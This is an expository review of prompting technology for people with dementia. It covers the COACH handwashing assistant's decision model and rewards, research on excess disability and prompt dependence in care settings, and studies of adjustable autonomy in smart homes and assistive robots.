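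### How a partially observable model works

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. At the sink, it includes whether the woman's hands are soapy, whether the water is on, where her hands are and whether she is aware of what she is doing. COACH can't see the state directly. It gets observations, such as a camera report that her hands are near the soap, and these are sometimes wrong. So it keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible state, and updates it after each observation.

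The model also needs a probability for each way an action could change the state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. The state must therefore include anything relevant from the past, which is why the MDP version's state includes the number of prompts the person has already had for the current step.

Rewards are points for good results and penalties for undesirable actions. A policy assigns an action to every possible belief. The best policy has the highest expected point total over the whole task, with later points counting slightly less. Finding it exactly is impractical for a model of this size, so Hoey and colleagues used an approximate method, which took 42 hours. COACH could then run in real time because at the sink it only had to update its belief and look up the action.

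### The reward values

Boger and colleagues published the points they used in 2005 for both an MDP and an early POMDP.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The person finishes washing their hands | +300 |
| The person completes a step for the first time | +3 |
| General prompt | −4 |
| Moderate prompt | −5 |
| Specific prompt | −7 |
| Call to the caregiver | −1,000 |

COACH incurs a penalty for every prompt, so it should stay silent if the person is likely to manage alone. The penalty is larger for a detailed prompt than for a general one, so COACH should choose the general prompt if both would work equally well. It gains no points for leading someone through the same step again.

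However, the preference for less help is weak. The penalty for a specific prompt is only three points larger than for a general one, and finishing earns 300 points, so the specific prompt is the better choice if it raises the chance of finishing by more than one percentage point.

These penalties don't guarantee least-to-most prompting either. Suppose the specific prompt always works. Giving it immediately incurs a penalty of seven points. Starting with the general prompt incurs four points, plus another seven if it fails, so its average penalty is lower only if it works more than 57% of the time (4/7). A person who rarely responds to general prompts should therefore get a specific one first.

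Boger and colleagues set an artificially high penalty for calling the caregiver so that COACH would never call, because they wanted to compare its prompts with a human's. In ordinary use, the penalty determines when COACH stops prompting and calls the caregiver. With a penalty of 100 points, COACH should call when the person's chance of finishing without the caregiver falls below about two-thirds. With a penalty of 200 points, it should call when the chance falls below a third. These thresholds assume that a call also leads to a finished handwash, and they ignore the penalties for further prompts.

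Boger and colleagues chose the reward values after brief conversations with caregivers, earlier trials and experiments with different versions of the model. They found that caregivers had trouble putting numbers on the downside of a prompt or the benefit of partial success, but could often recognise a good policy when they saw one. They planned to show caregivers how COACH behaved and adjust the rewards until it behaved as the caregivers advised. Hoey and colleagues later added a penalty for prompting twice in a row, and increased the penalty for calling the caregiver when the person seemed aware or responsive.

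### From a camera report to an action

Suppose a woman has wet her hands and should now use the soap. From what she was just doing, COACH estimates a 40% chance that her hands are at the soap and a 60% chance that they are idle in the sink. Boger and colleagues assumed the camera would report the right place 75% of the time and each of the five wrong places 5% of the time.

If the camera reports that her hands are at the soap, COACH multiplies each probability by the chance of getting that report. This gives 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 for the soap and 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for the sink. Dividing each by their total, 0.33, gives the new belief.

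| Where her hands are | Before the report | After a report of "soap" | After a report of "sink" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the soap | 40% | 91% | 4% |
| Idle in the sink | 60% | 9% | 96% |

To choose an action, COACH also needs an estimate of how much a prompt would help. Suppose that if she is idle, a general prompt raises her chance of finishing from 50% to 70%. That gains 60 points, or 56 after subtracting the four-point penalty for prompting. If she is already reaching for the soap, the prompt may distract her and lower her chance from 90% to 88%. That loses six points, or ten with the penalty. By the formula Horvitz used for LookOut, COACH should prompt if the probability that she is idle exceeds 10/(10 + 56), or about 15%.

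A report of "soap" lowers the probability from 60%, at which COACH would have prompted, to 9%, so COACH waits. If a specific prompt had the same effects, its larger penalty would raise the threshold for prompting to about 20%.

COACH updates its belief about responsiveness in the same way. In the 2005 POMDP, if someone hadn't responded two time steps after a prompt to dry their hands, the policy repeated the prompt if the person was probably responsive and waited if they were probably slow. The MDP didn't distinguish between the two and repeated the prompt in both cases, which could annoy a slower person.

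### Escalation in practice

The POMDP can start a step with a stronger prompt, whereas a helper using least-to-most prompting starts with the weakest. On one woman's first day with COACH, she used the soap, turned on the water and rinsed her hands by herself, then paused. At about 40 seconds, COACH gave its first prompt, a video showing her how to turn off the water. She went to the tap but got stuck there. A second prompt got her moving again, and she finished drying her hands at about 80 seconds.

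COACH started with a short spoken prompt for the 89-year-old woman who ignored its prompts to use the soap. When it gave that prompt, 31 seconds in, it assigned roughly equal probabilities to the water being on and off, but a fairly high probability to her not being fully aware of what she was doing. When she didn't respond, the probability that she needed a stronger prompt rose, so COACH skipped the more detailed spoken prompt and played a video. The probability that she was unaware and wouldn't respond to any prompt then rose, so COACH called the caregiver at about 70 seconds. It had waited 18 seconds between the two prompts, whereas Hanniffy and Kelly taught care staff to wait three.

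This flexibility could spare people a series of prompts that don't work for them. But if COACH's belief about someone is wrong, it can give them far more help than they need from the first prompt.

### Whether stronger prompts work better

Escalation assumes that a person who doesn't respond to one prompt is more likely to respond to the next. Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues describe a test of this with the MDP version of COACH in *The Use of an Intelligent Prompting System for People with Dementia*. "Mrs Smith", an 84-year-old with severe Alzheimer's disease (MMSE score 1 out of 30), received prompts ranging from the equivalent of "Use the towel" to "John, use the blue towel on your right". She responded to only 6% of 325 prompts, and some steps took five or more before she responded or the caregiver stepped in. She often didn't fully understand the directions, and longer ones may be harder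 to understand. She still completed more steps without the caregiver in the phases with COACH (averages of 2.1 and 2.8 out of six) than in those without it (0.8, 1.6 and 1.7).

Her results were one reason the researchers added videos, but a video isn't always a stronger prompt than speech. In *Using simple technology to prompt multistep tasks in the home*, Boyd, Evans and colleagues (2015) tested prompts with nine people who had mild to moderate dementia. Spoken and written prompts worked better than videos or pictures for a task with a card and an envelope, but not for using a CD player. However, the review *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* includes a study in which videos worked better than audio. It also describes successful systems that were much simpler than COACH. In these systems, a person reaching for an object broke a beam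 of light, and a Walkman played the spoken prompts.

People with milder impairments may need only weak prompts. For *Naturalistic Assessment of Everyday Activities and Prompting Technologies in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2013), Seelye, Schmitter-Edgecombe and colleagues tested 47 healthy older adults and 47 with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking less severe than dementia. Participants did eight set tasks, such as cooking oatmeal, in an apartment fitted with sensors. If they made a mistake, they first got an indirect prompt hinting at what was wrong, then a direct prompt naming the step, then a video.

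The indirect prompt was generally enough to get people in every group back on track. The 29 participants who had problems with memory and at least one other ability made more mistakes and needed more prompts than the others, but they didn't need stronger ones. Raising the prompt level in response to their frequent mistakes would therefore have given them too much help. In a dissertation on the same work, *Smart Environment Prompting Technologies for Everyday Activities in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Seelye (2013) calls the apartment "experimenter-assisted", so the results are better evidence about the prompts than about a machine's ability to detect mistakes.

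*Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia* (Cannings, Brookman and colleagues, 2024) reports three home experiments that compared forms of prompt on a tablet. In the first, 11 people with dementia responded to prompts for simple actions such as drinking water. Each prompt paired text, an icon or a photograph with a spoken instruction, a symbolic sound or silence. Care partners, mostly relatives, rated whether each prompt had worked. Spoken instructions worked best, and the choice of text, icon or photograph made no significant difference. Prompts worked in 74–81% of trials for people with mild to moderate dementia but in only 37% for people with severe dementia. The 37% figure comes from just 90 trials, as many as two participants would complete.

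In the second experiment, nine of the same people washed their hands and made a sandwich with one, three or seven prompts. Depending on the version, 79–92% of prompts worked, and the differences were not statistically significant. Care partners gave fewer direct instructions when the tablet broke the task into more steps, which suggests that the extra prompts made people more independent of their relatives. But seven prompts were too many for some people. One woman wanted to turn on the tap to rinse her hands before the tablet prompted her.

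The third experiment tested ways of getting 17 people to start and continue a colouring task. Researchers who watched the videos judged that participants started without help 43% of the time, while care partners put it at 63%. Adding a spoken message or a flashing screen to the opening tone made no difference. Alerts every 30 seconds kept people working on each step for longer, but didn't make their colouring more accurate or complete.

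In all three experiments, care partners often had to draw the person's attention to the tablet. An assistant that responds to every failure with a more detailed prompt may therefore not help when the person hasn't noticed the original one.

### What a therapist can do that COACH can't

A therapist knows what task the person is doing, often because the two of them chose it together. COACH can track progress only through handwashing, the one task in its model. In the eight-week trial, the caregiver set the task, and after she stepped in to help, a technician in the next room entered the step the person had reached. An ordinary home would usually have neither the caregiver nor the technician.

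A therapist can also often see why a prompt failed, but COACH's overhead camera shows only the hands and towel. If the woman doesn't reach for the soap, she may not have heard or understood the prompt, or she may be unable to find the soap or not want to use it. All four can look the same on camera. Hoey and colleagues note that COACH had no "ears", although users often spoke to it.

Better information about the hands wouldn't remove this disadvantage. Boger and colleagues filmed an actor playing a person with dementia. In some sessions an experienced caregiver prompted the actor in her own way, and in others she read out prompts that the MDP chose. A researcher entered the hand positions manually, so the MDP didn't have to rely on a camera. Thirty other caregivers watched six of the videos without knowing that a computer had chosen some of the prompts. They rated the caregiver's own prompting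 higher on all five measures, including timing and level of detail. In the MDP sessions, they criticised the lack of response when the actor asked questions such as "where's the soap?"

Newer systems can respond to speech. Cannings and colleagues cite a later version of COACH in which voice interaction worked much better for people with dementia than relying on the camera, and the CrossSense smart glasses can answer a wearer's questions. Other designs rely on a person to operate them. *Technology options to help people with dementia or acquired cognitive impairment* (Lancioni, Desideri and colleagues, 2021) describes six types of prompting system, including robots that someone operates remotely and tablets that users operate themselves.

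COACH can't help physically, for instance by guiding someone's hands. Its strongest prompt is a video, which many people don't respond to, so it has to be able to call someone for help. But because it can't physically move people, it also can't force them to wash when they don't want to.

### Escalating on a wrong guess

Suppose a woman uses the soap so quickly that the camera misses it. COACH prompts her to use it, and she ignores the prompt because she already has. Suppose also that COACH had assigned equal probabilities to two possibilities: that she responds to short spoken prompts, and that she needs a video. If a short prompt works 80% of the time for the first kind of person and 10% for the second, one ignored prompt raises the probability that she needs a video from 50% to 82%. COACH then gives her a stronger prompt for a step she has already done.

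The stronger prompt can do more harm because it is harder to ignore. If she obeys, she puts soap on clean hands and has to rinse them again, as happened to some people in the trial. The third version's rewards could make this worse because they penalize prompts less when the person seems unaware, and COACH treats a long period without a change in behaviour as evidence of low awareness.

Many of Mrs Smith's false alarms occurred because the camera missed her movements. Almost half of these were prompts to turn off the water, a step the camera could miss if she did it quickly. Mihailidis and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 6.5% for her, but their counts give 65%, because COACH prompted her on 41 of the 63 occasions when she had done nothing wrong.

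A wrong prompt can also make the person's later behaviour harder to interpret. If someone takes their hands away from the tap without a prompt, the third version of COACH treats this as evidence that they have turned on the water. If they do so just after a prompt to use the soap, they may have abandoned the tap to follow the prompt. COACH then has weaker evidence that the water is on when it chooses its next prompt.

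The error is hardest to correct if the person doesn't want to do the task. A helper who isn't sure whether a woman wants to brush her teeth should think it less likely after each failed prompt. COACH can't do this, because its model has no state in which the person doesn't want to wash. Failed prompts can only change its estimates of the person's progress, awareness, responsiveness and level of dementia. The 89-year-old often told COACH that she didn't want to use the soap. In the session that Hoey and colleagues describe, she had already rinsed her hands and started to dry them when COACH first prompted her to use it, so she may have thought she had finished.

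The POMDP offers some protection against wrong guesses about the current step, because it can wait for more evidence when its belief is spread across many states. Hoey and colleagues compared it in simulations with a policy that always acted on the single most likely state, which prompted more aggressively. For simulated users with the mildest dementia, who were aware and responded to minimal prompts, the POMDP scored 8.3 and the aggressive policy 3.7. For the most impaired, who were unaware and didn't respond to prompts, the aggressive policy did better, scoring 6.8 to the POMDP's 3.8.

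The POMDP's average score across all types of user was 4.9, compared with 4.2 for the aggressive policy and 3.8 for a simple set of handwritten thresholds. These differences were not statistically significant, so the simulations don't show that the more complex model chooses better prompts. Every simulated user had come to the sink to wash their hands, so the tests couldn't measure the harm from prompting someone who was there for another reason.

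## How too much help creates dependence

A prompt that someone doesn't need usually wastes a few seconds and causes some irritation. If the same prompt comes every morning for months, they may no longer start the step without it. COACH's reward values covered one handwash at a time, so they didn't account for abilities a person might lose over several weeks.

### Excess disability and prompt dependence

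In 1971, Brody and colleagues wrote about excess disability, which is disability greater than a person's impairment can explain. *An Art Gallery Access Programme for people with dementia* (MacPherson, Bird and colleagues, 2009) recounts a case from earlier research by Sabat. A caregiver assumed that a person with dementia couldn't cut up food, follow instructions or make decisions, and reported that the person was withdrawn at home and "did nothing". Staff at a day centre found the same person "extremely helpful". The disease was the same in both places, so it can't explain the difference.

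MacPherson and colleagues took people with dementia to discuss artworks at the National Gallery of Australia once a week for six weeks. Eight lived in residential care, where they were often withdrawn or disturbed. At the gallery, the researchers recorded them as engaged in 79% of observations during the first session. Anxious care staff tried to interpret the guides' words for them, so the researchers asked the staff to sit out of sight. The researchers didn't film the residents in their care homes, so the contrast depends on staff reports. Staff had also chosen people they expected to benefit.

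Prompt dependence is a form of excess disability in which a person does a task only when prompted, even though they can do it unprompted. Weyman, Imler and Kelly (2024), in *Addressing Prompt Dependency in the Treatment of Challenging Behavior*, give the example of someone who turns on a light because a therapist says "Turn on the light", not because the room is dark.

Relying on a tool is different from the dependence that too much help creates. Baltes and Carstensen (1996), in *The Process of Successful Ageing*, mention hearing aids, and blind readers who learn Braille or listen to recorded books. These readers depend on Braille or recordings, but they gain access to books they otherwise couldn't read.

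### What happens when help is reduced

While an assistant keeps prompting, someone who is slow to remember a step can look the same as someone who can't remember it. Suppose a woman takes about ten seconds to remember the soap. If the assistant prompts her after three seconds, its records will show that she always used the soap after a prompt, as they would for someone who can't remember it at all. If the assistant waits 20 seconds, only the woman who is slow to remember will start by herself.

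Reducing the help is therefore a useful test, but the result can take time to interpret.

| Situation | Just after help is reduced | After more time and practice |
|---|---|---|
| The disease has removed the ability | The person can't do the step | They still can't |
| A carer has been doing a task that the person can do | The person does more than before | They keep the gain |
| The person depends on a prompt | They wait, and the task stops | They begin to start unprompted |
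| The person relies on a tool | The task becomes harder or impossible | Little changes until they get the tool back |

An immediate drop in performance proves little, because three of the four rows predict it. Comparing how well people manage alone before and after a period of help is more informative. Even then, someone with dementia may do worse after six months because the disease has progressed. Researchers can allow for this by including a similar group that got less help.

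In a 1982 experiment, Avorn and Langer randomly assigned 72 nursing home residents to get help with a jigsaw puzzle, to get only encouragement, or to be left alone. When the residents later worked on a jigsaw by themselves, those who had been helped did worse than those who had only been encouraged. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the helped group started out less able. But doing a jigsaw isn't a lifelong habit like dressing, so the experiment can't show how much of the disability in nursing homes comes from too much help.

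### Reducing help with morning care

*Excess disability during morning care in nursing home residents with dementia* (Rogers, 2000) compared two ways of helping 17 severely impaired residents to wash and dress. Under usual care, caregivers tended to support dependence. Under functional rehabilitation, they gave residents more chances to act for themselves and used spoken help, both direct instructions and less direct prompts, in place of physical help.

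Residents did more for themselves under functional rehabilitation, without becoming more disruptive. They also made appropriate requests for help, so the approach didn't leave them to struggle. Its main disadvantage was that it took more time than usual care did.

A larger study followed 84 residents of five nursing homes in Pittsburgh. Their average MMSE score was about 6 out of 30, which indicates severe cognitive impairment. Researchers observed five days of usual care, then five days of an individual programme to find and encourage the skills each resident still had. During the programme, residents spent a larger share of the time dressing themselves, with or without assistance, and were less disruptive. The gains lasted through three more weeks of the same approach.

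The speed of the improvement is the best evidence that the residents had excess disability. Five days is probably too short to relearn how to dress, so the residents must have already had abilities that their usual care didn't let them use. All of them had usual care first, so extra attention from the researchers or staff could explain part of the change. The new approach again took considerably longer than usual care.

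### How carers reward dependence

Margret Baltes, a psychologist who studied ageing, thought that the way nursing home staff responded to residents could teach them to be dependent. For *Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents* (Baltes, Burgess and Stewart, 1980), observers recorded six staff members caring for 48 residents for an hour on each of 11 mornings. Staff most often didn't respond when a resident did something independently, but when a resident acted dependently, they almost always responded in a way that supported the dependence, such as by doing the task.

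Psychologists expect people to repeat behaviour that brings a reward. If a woman gets help and company when she waits for someone to button her cardigan, but no response when she buttons it herself, she has a reason to wait.

*On the social ecology of dependence and independence* found the same pattern among 40 residents, whom researchers observed for 14 days on three occasions, three months apart. But their behaviour changed little between occasions, and longer-term residents behaved much like newer ones. If staff were gradually training residents to be dependent, the longer-term residents should have been more dependent. The training may happen soon after people move in, or many may already be dependent when they arrive. In the 1980 study, residents also acted independently more often than dependently, although staff seldom rewarded independence.

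*The distinctiveness of human aging II* describes later work in which Baltes and Wahl found that caregivers often treated older people as needing help whether or not they did. People treated this way can come to need the help. More recent observations suggest that this still happens. *The Support of Autonomy for Nursing Home Residents with Dementia*, by Hoek, Verbeek and colleagues (2019), reports 1,815 observations of morning care for 55 people in the Netherlands. Some staff took over tasks regardless of whether the resident was able to make a choice.

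Staff often have practical reasons for taking over. In *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 nursing assistants from five nursing homes in Hunan, China. The assistants were short of time and staff, and they expected to be held responsible if a resident got hurt. Families often wanted them to take over more of what the resident was doing. Some assistants used the general care level on an assessment form to decide how much to help, but the form didn't list the tasks the resident could still do.

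### Lost practice and confidence

Relatives can also help too much. For *Designing technology to support greater participation of people living with dementia*, Wilson, Doyle and colleagues (2024) interviewed five men in Ireland with early-stage dementia, four of their relatives and five health professionals. One professional described families who deliver groceries to someone who used to walk to the shop. The person then loses exercise, conversation and practice at shopping. Another said relatives often do the housework while the person is still in bed, so the person has less to do and stays there hours longer.

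Excess disability can eventually become a lasting loss of ability through lack of practice. Someone who stops walking to the shop because their family delivers the groceries may become too weak to walk there. If the family then stops delivering, the person's failure to go will look like proof that the deliveries were always necessary.

People can also lose confidence. One of the men said he had been terrified of going for a drink with his brothers without his wife, though he couldn't explain why. The health professionals said people with early dementia fear making mistakes, and relatives who notice the mistakes may take over the whole activity. The person may then become even less willing to try. Wilson and colleagues call the result learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they no longer expect their efforts to succeed. During the interviews, some relatives answered questions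 for the person with dementia. With so few participants, the study can show how too much help might cause dependence, but not how often it does.

A person can become prompt dependent without losing skill or confidence. If a prompt always comes, waiting for it takes less effort than remembering the next step. Helpers who prompt quickly make this more likely, because the person rarely has time to start alone.

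### Treating prompt dependence

Therapists use three main treatments for prompt dependence. They can wait longer before prompting, gradually weaken the prompt (fading), or give a better reward for acting without a prompt (differential reinforcement). Much of the research involves people with autism or developmental disabilities.

Weyman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Gorgan and Kodak compared these treatments in three people who could reliably do tasks such as laundry or cleaning a bathroom after a prompt, but didn't do them independently. Waiting longer worked best for the first participant and differential reinforcement for the second. For the third, waiting longer and fading worked equally well.

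Weyman and colleagues treated a 16-year-old autistic girl with an intellectual disability who hurt herself partly to get toys. Therapists taught her to ask for them by pressing "Toys, please" on a tablet. They used time delay, waiting longer and longer before each prompt, but she made fewer requests as the delay grew, and none without a prompt in the last eight sessions.

The therapists then alternated four treatments in five-minute sessions. In one, they gave no prompts, which was their version of waiting longer. In the others, they waited 15 seconds before prompting. In differential reinforcement, Scarlett got toys and attention if she asked unprompted, but only toys if she needed a prompt. In fading, they shortened "Press the button" until only the sound "P" was left, and then said nothing. In the fourth treatment, they guided her finger to the button. The table shows the average number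 of times per minute that Scarlett did each thing.

| Treatment | Unprompted requests | Prompted requests | Self-injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 0.3 | – | 1.4 |
| Differential reinforcement | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Fading | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Physical guidance | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Physical guidance produced the most unprompted requests, perhaps because Scarlett disliked it. Earlier tests had suggested that she also hurt herself to escape social contact, and the researchers expected her to press the button sooner to avoid being touched. A treatment that works this way puts pressure on the person, even if it makes them more independent.

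When the therapists later stopped all prompts, Scarlett often asked for toys by herself. When they briefly went back to giving her toys when she hurt herself, self-injury rose. After they stopped, it fell to zero, and she continued to ask for toys. The results are encouraging, but Weyman and colleagues can't tell which treatment was responsible. All four treatments taught the same action, so learning from one could have affected her behaviour in the others. Scarlett also hurt herself frequently during the comparison, which is a serious drawback of making someone wait.

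It isn't clear how well these treatments would work for people with dementia. Scarlett was learning a new skill, whereas a woman with dementia may be losing an old one as her helper fades the prompts. Differential reinforcement may be easier to apply. The staff whom Baltes and colleagues observed could talk to residents who were buttoning their own cardigans, instead of giving them attention mainly when they needed help.

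### Whether machines cause dependence

The five people with moderate dementia in COACH's eight-week trial did worse when the researchers withdrew the system's prompts. Dependence on the prompts could explain this, but so could a real need for them. Comparing the sessions before people first used COACH with the sessions after they stopped is more useful.

The earlier test with Mrs Smith allows this comparison for one person. In the two later phases without COACH, she completed about twice as many steps alone as she had before first using it. If she had become dependent on it, she should have completed fewer. However, she rarely responded to the prompts, so she was unlikely to become dependent on them. The 81-year-old man in the eight-week trial would be a better test case, because he responded to prompts more often than any other participant.

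Even the eight-week trial included only 20 sessions with COACH per person, far fewer than someone would have in a year of daily use at home. A stronger study would randomly assign people to use a prompting device or get ordinary care for several months. It would regularly test both groups without the device, with a caregiver nearby for safety. It would also record how long people took to start each step, since someone who has learned to wait for a prompt may still complete the task.

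We might expect machines to cause some dependence because they can give the same prompt at the same point every day, which makes the prompt easy to rely on. A device can also affect confidence, for better or worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a study in which technology increased feelings of both autonomy and incapacity among people with dementia.

But a machine can avoid some of the pressures that lead carers to take over. It doesn't have other residents to dress, so it can wait as long as the person needs. It can also shorten its prompts over time and record each step the person starts alone. For a step where a delay is harmless, such as using soap, a designer could make the assistant wait 30 seconds instead of ten on one randomly chosen morning in five. If the person usually starts the step alone on those mornings, the normal wait is too short. The designer could then lengthen it without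 withdrawing help from someone who needs it.

### When compensation matters more than practice

Practice has limited value when a disease will eventually remove the ability. A woman with dementia might spend months practising managing her pills and lose the skill a year later, while a pill dispenser would help her from the first day.

Many dementia specialists favour memory aids even when the disease is mild. Suwa, Yumoto and colleagues (2019), in *Characteristics of care methods for daily life disabilities in Alzheimer's type dementia*, surveyed 568 nurses and dementia care leaders in Japan about which methods help people stay independent. For mild Alzheimer's disease, the methods respondents considered useful included medication calendars, written notes and spoken reminders. For moderate disease, they included marking important objects and giving people the chance to finish tasks themselves.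 For severe disease, they included explaining each action in order and confirming what the person intended to do. The survey measured professional opinion, not results for patients. The researchers also chose in advance which methods to ask about at each stage, so the answers can't show that a method stops being useful at the next stage.

Baltes and Carstensen make a broader case for compensation. They think people age successfully by concentrating on the goals that matter most to them, finding new ways to do what they can no longer do the old way, and developing the abilities they still have. An old marathon runner might enter fewer races, on easier courses, and take longer to warm up. People can also let someone else take over one activity so that they can keep up others. A woman who lets a helper dress her may have enough energy left to visit a friend.

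Baltes and Carstensen add that dependence can secure social contact. A resident who waits for help with her cardigan may be making a sensible choice if morning care is her main chance to talk to someone. Making her dress alone would take away the conversation as well as the help. But they don't defend overprotective care. They think many older people face too few demands, and report that training can reverse long-standing dependence.

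Holding back help also has immediate drawbacks. One nursing assistant interviewed by Chen and colleagues said some residents refused to walk regularly because it was too tiring. A resident who takes much longer to dress may miss the start of breakfast. She may also feel humiliated if she struggles with a button while a helper who could fasten it watches.

Accepting help can be compatible with autonomy. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* found that residents who experienced more autonomy were more willing to rely on staff. It also cites research in which people who felt ashamed of their impairments experienced less autonomy and sought less help. If a helper's refusal makes someone ashamed, they may stop asking for help they need.

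The Rogers study is evidence that carers can reduce help without upsetting people, because the residents didn't become more disruptive and felt able to ask for assistance. But disruption is a crude measure of distress, because someone can feel humiliated without showing it. The carers also replaced physical help with spoken help, which is much easier to accept than no help.

Whether to reduce help depends on the task as well as the person's ability. A health professional interviewed by Wilson and colleagues advised couples to keep their usual household roles, so that someone who has always made the porridge keeps making it. If a husband starts to leave out steps, his wife could wait longer before reminding him, because the job gives him a useful role at home. If he finds fastening buttons exhausting and doesn't care who does it, she can reasonably do it for him, even if he could manage with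 practice.

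## Letting users set how much the system does

The right amount of help depends on the person, the task and sometimes the time of day, and a designer can't predict all of these. Some systems therefore let people change how much the system does on its own while they use it. Researchers call this adjustable autonomy. It lets users hand over tasks they don't want to do while keeping any they don't trust the system with. *Perceptions of Autonomy* (Ball and Callaghan, 2011) quotes a description of its aim as a "sweet spot" between convenience and comfort.

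A setting like this can control several things. A woman using a prompting system at her sink could turn off its camera, stop it from deciding when to speak, keep it from operating the tap or stop it from learning her habits. Changing one doesn't change the others, so if she only stops the system from speaking, the camera may stay on.

Designers also have to decide who can change the setting. Users of LookOut, the email assistant, could set its thresholds, but a caregiver or an installer may do this for someone else. The system can also adjust itself. *Explorations of Autonomy* (Ball and Callaghan, 2012) mentions PERSIST, a European project whose software ran by itself and asked the user for help when it was uncertain. Occupants may be unable to change some rules at all. *Intelligent Environments* (Callaghan, 2013) describes software for buildings in which owners or regulators permanently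 fix the rules on safety and security.

Finally, a system may let people change the setting at any moment, before each task, or only at installation. Changing it during a task is most useful when something is going wrong, but the user has to notice the problem and know what to do about it.

### A ten-level scale

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank ranked degrees of automation in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Parasuraman and colleagues restated the ranking in 2000 as a ten-point scale, which Ball and Callaghan reproduce. The table illustrates the scale with the example of a woman who has left a pan on a hot hob.

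| Level | What the computer does | At the hob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | She notices the pan or she doesn't |
| 2 | Offers every option | It lists everything she could do |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It suggests turning the hob down or off |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It suggests turning the hob off |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It turns the hob off if she says yes |
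| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto | It turns the hob off in a minute unless she presses a button |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | It turns the hob off and tells her |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if asked | It explains only if she asks why the hob is cold |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person if it decides to | It may or may not tell her |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | It turns the hob off whatever she says or does |

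The scale is useful for comparing designs, but it combines several differences in a single ranking. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, levels 5 and 6 in whether she has to give permission, and levels 7 to 10 mainly in what she is told afterwards. The scale leaves out how easily she can reverse the action. A level 7 system that lets her turn the hob back on with one touch may leave her with more control than a level 6 system whose veto button she can't find in time.

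COACH, the handwashing assistant, is also hard to assign to a single level. It only suggests the next step, which fits level 4, but it watches continuously and decides by itself when to speak. Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this problem by dividing a system's work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level. COACH is highly automated at the first three stages and not at all at the fourth, because it leaves the washing to the user. Ball and Callaghan add a fifth stage, governance, in which the system makes and revises its own rules.

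Even with separate stages, a level of automation describes what the machine does better than it predicts how people will use it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with a critic that such models may not describe behaviour in complex, real systems. They call for research on the problems of real workplaces instead of artificial tasks.

### A home with four settings

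Ball and Callaghan built an adjustable system in the iSpace, an experimental two-bedroom flat at the University of Essex. The flat runs on rules such as "if the room is occupied, turn on the lights". The system's four settings determine who writes these rules, the user or an agent (software that learns from what the user does).

| Setting | Who makes the rules |
|---|---|
| Full autonomy | The agent writes, activates and changes rules by itself |
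| High autonomy | The agent writes rules, but the user must confirm each one |
| Low autonomy | The user writes rules and can ask the agent for suggestions |
| No autonomy | The user writes rules without help |

Each rule has a confidence score between 0 and 1 and, in the researchers' example, becomes active at 0.9. Suppose a man turns on a lamp when he sits down in the evening. The agent creates a rule with a score of 0.1 and adds 0.1 each time he does it again. At full autonomy, the agent would start turning on the lamp for him after the ninth evening. At high autonomy, the score can't rise above 0.75 until he confirms the rule. Scores fall slowly over time, so the agent eventually drops rules for habits he has given up. Rules he writes himself always score 1.

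The score measures how regularly he does something, not whether he wants the flat to do it for him. He may turn on the lamp every evening and still prefer to do it himself. Asking him to confirm the rule can catch such cases, and he only has to answer once instead of every evening.

The settings affect only how rules are created. An active rule runs without the user's confirmation, no matter who wrote it, so an apartment set to "no autonomy" can still turn on lights by itself. This suits people who can foresee what they will want. Someone who has forgotten writing a rule may find its effects as puzzling as those of a rule the agent created.

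### What people chose and why

Before testing the flat, Ball and Callaghan surveyed people online about the four settings, which they explained in an animated video. They received 159 responses in three months. About 70% of respondents had a degree, 70% used a computer for more than 30 hours a week, and only 3% were over 65.

In the survey, more than 80% of people rated writing all the rules themselves as useful or very useful, compared with about 60% for giving the system full autonomy. The ranking changed when they chose a setting for particular parts of the home.

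| Part of the home | No autonomy | Low | High | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 13% | 29% | 36% | 20% |
| Heating | 13% | 30% | 39% | 16% |
| Entertainment | 28% | 37% | 25% | 11% |
| Security | 13% | 29% | 33% | 24% |
| Energy use | 3% | 28% | 39% | 28% |

On average across the five, 14% chose to write all the rules, 20% chose full autonomy, and nearly all the rest chose a setting in between. Perhaps writing rules sounds appealing until people think about how many they would need. The reversal is a reason not to rely on a general question such as "How much control do you want?" when setting up a system. More than 80% said it would be useful to choose a separate setting for each part of the home.

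Twenty people aged 20 to 45 then tried the flat, using a tablet to complete three short tasks. They wanted direct control of the television but were happy to let the agent run the air conditioning. Part of the reason was that heating follows a routine, so it is easier to predict than taste in programmes, which depends on mood. The harm from a mistake also mattered. Many didn't mind the agent getting the lights slightly wrong but worried that the curtains might open at an embarrassing moment.

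Participants were mainly concerned about staying in control and whether the agent would be reliable. High autonomy eased their concern about control because they felt the agent "put it in writing first", but some expected its requests for confirmation to become annoying. Many would lower the agent's autonomy when guests came, so that it didn't act on private habits or learn from visitors. Others would give it more to do once it had proved reliable. In the survey, by contrast, some people wanted to start with a lot of help and reduce it as they became more confident, so designers can't assume that everyone will move the setting in the same direction.

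Very few participants worried about losing skills. That is understandable among adults under 46 who are thinking about air conditioning, but dependence on prompts is a more serious risk for someone with dementia. A short visit also can't show which settings people would keep after a month.

### Robots that help people eat

People who can't feed themselves have more to gain from automation. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues tested a robotic arm that picks up pieces of fruit with a fork and brings them to the user's mouth. Ten people with mobility impairments used it in the laboratory, and eight more watched videos of an actor using it.

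In the low-autonomy version, the user chose the angle at which the fork picked up the fruit, the timing of the arm's approach, and the angle at which the arm offered the bite. Three other versions each automated one of these choices. The researchers also made the automated versions fail in some trials to see how people reacted.

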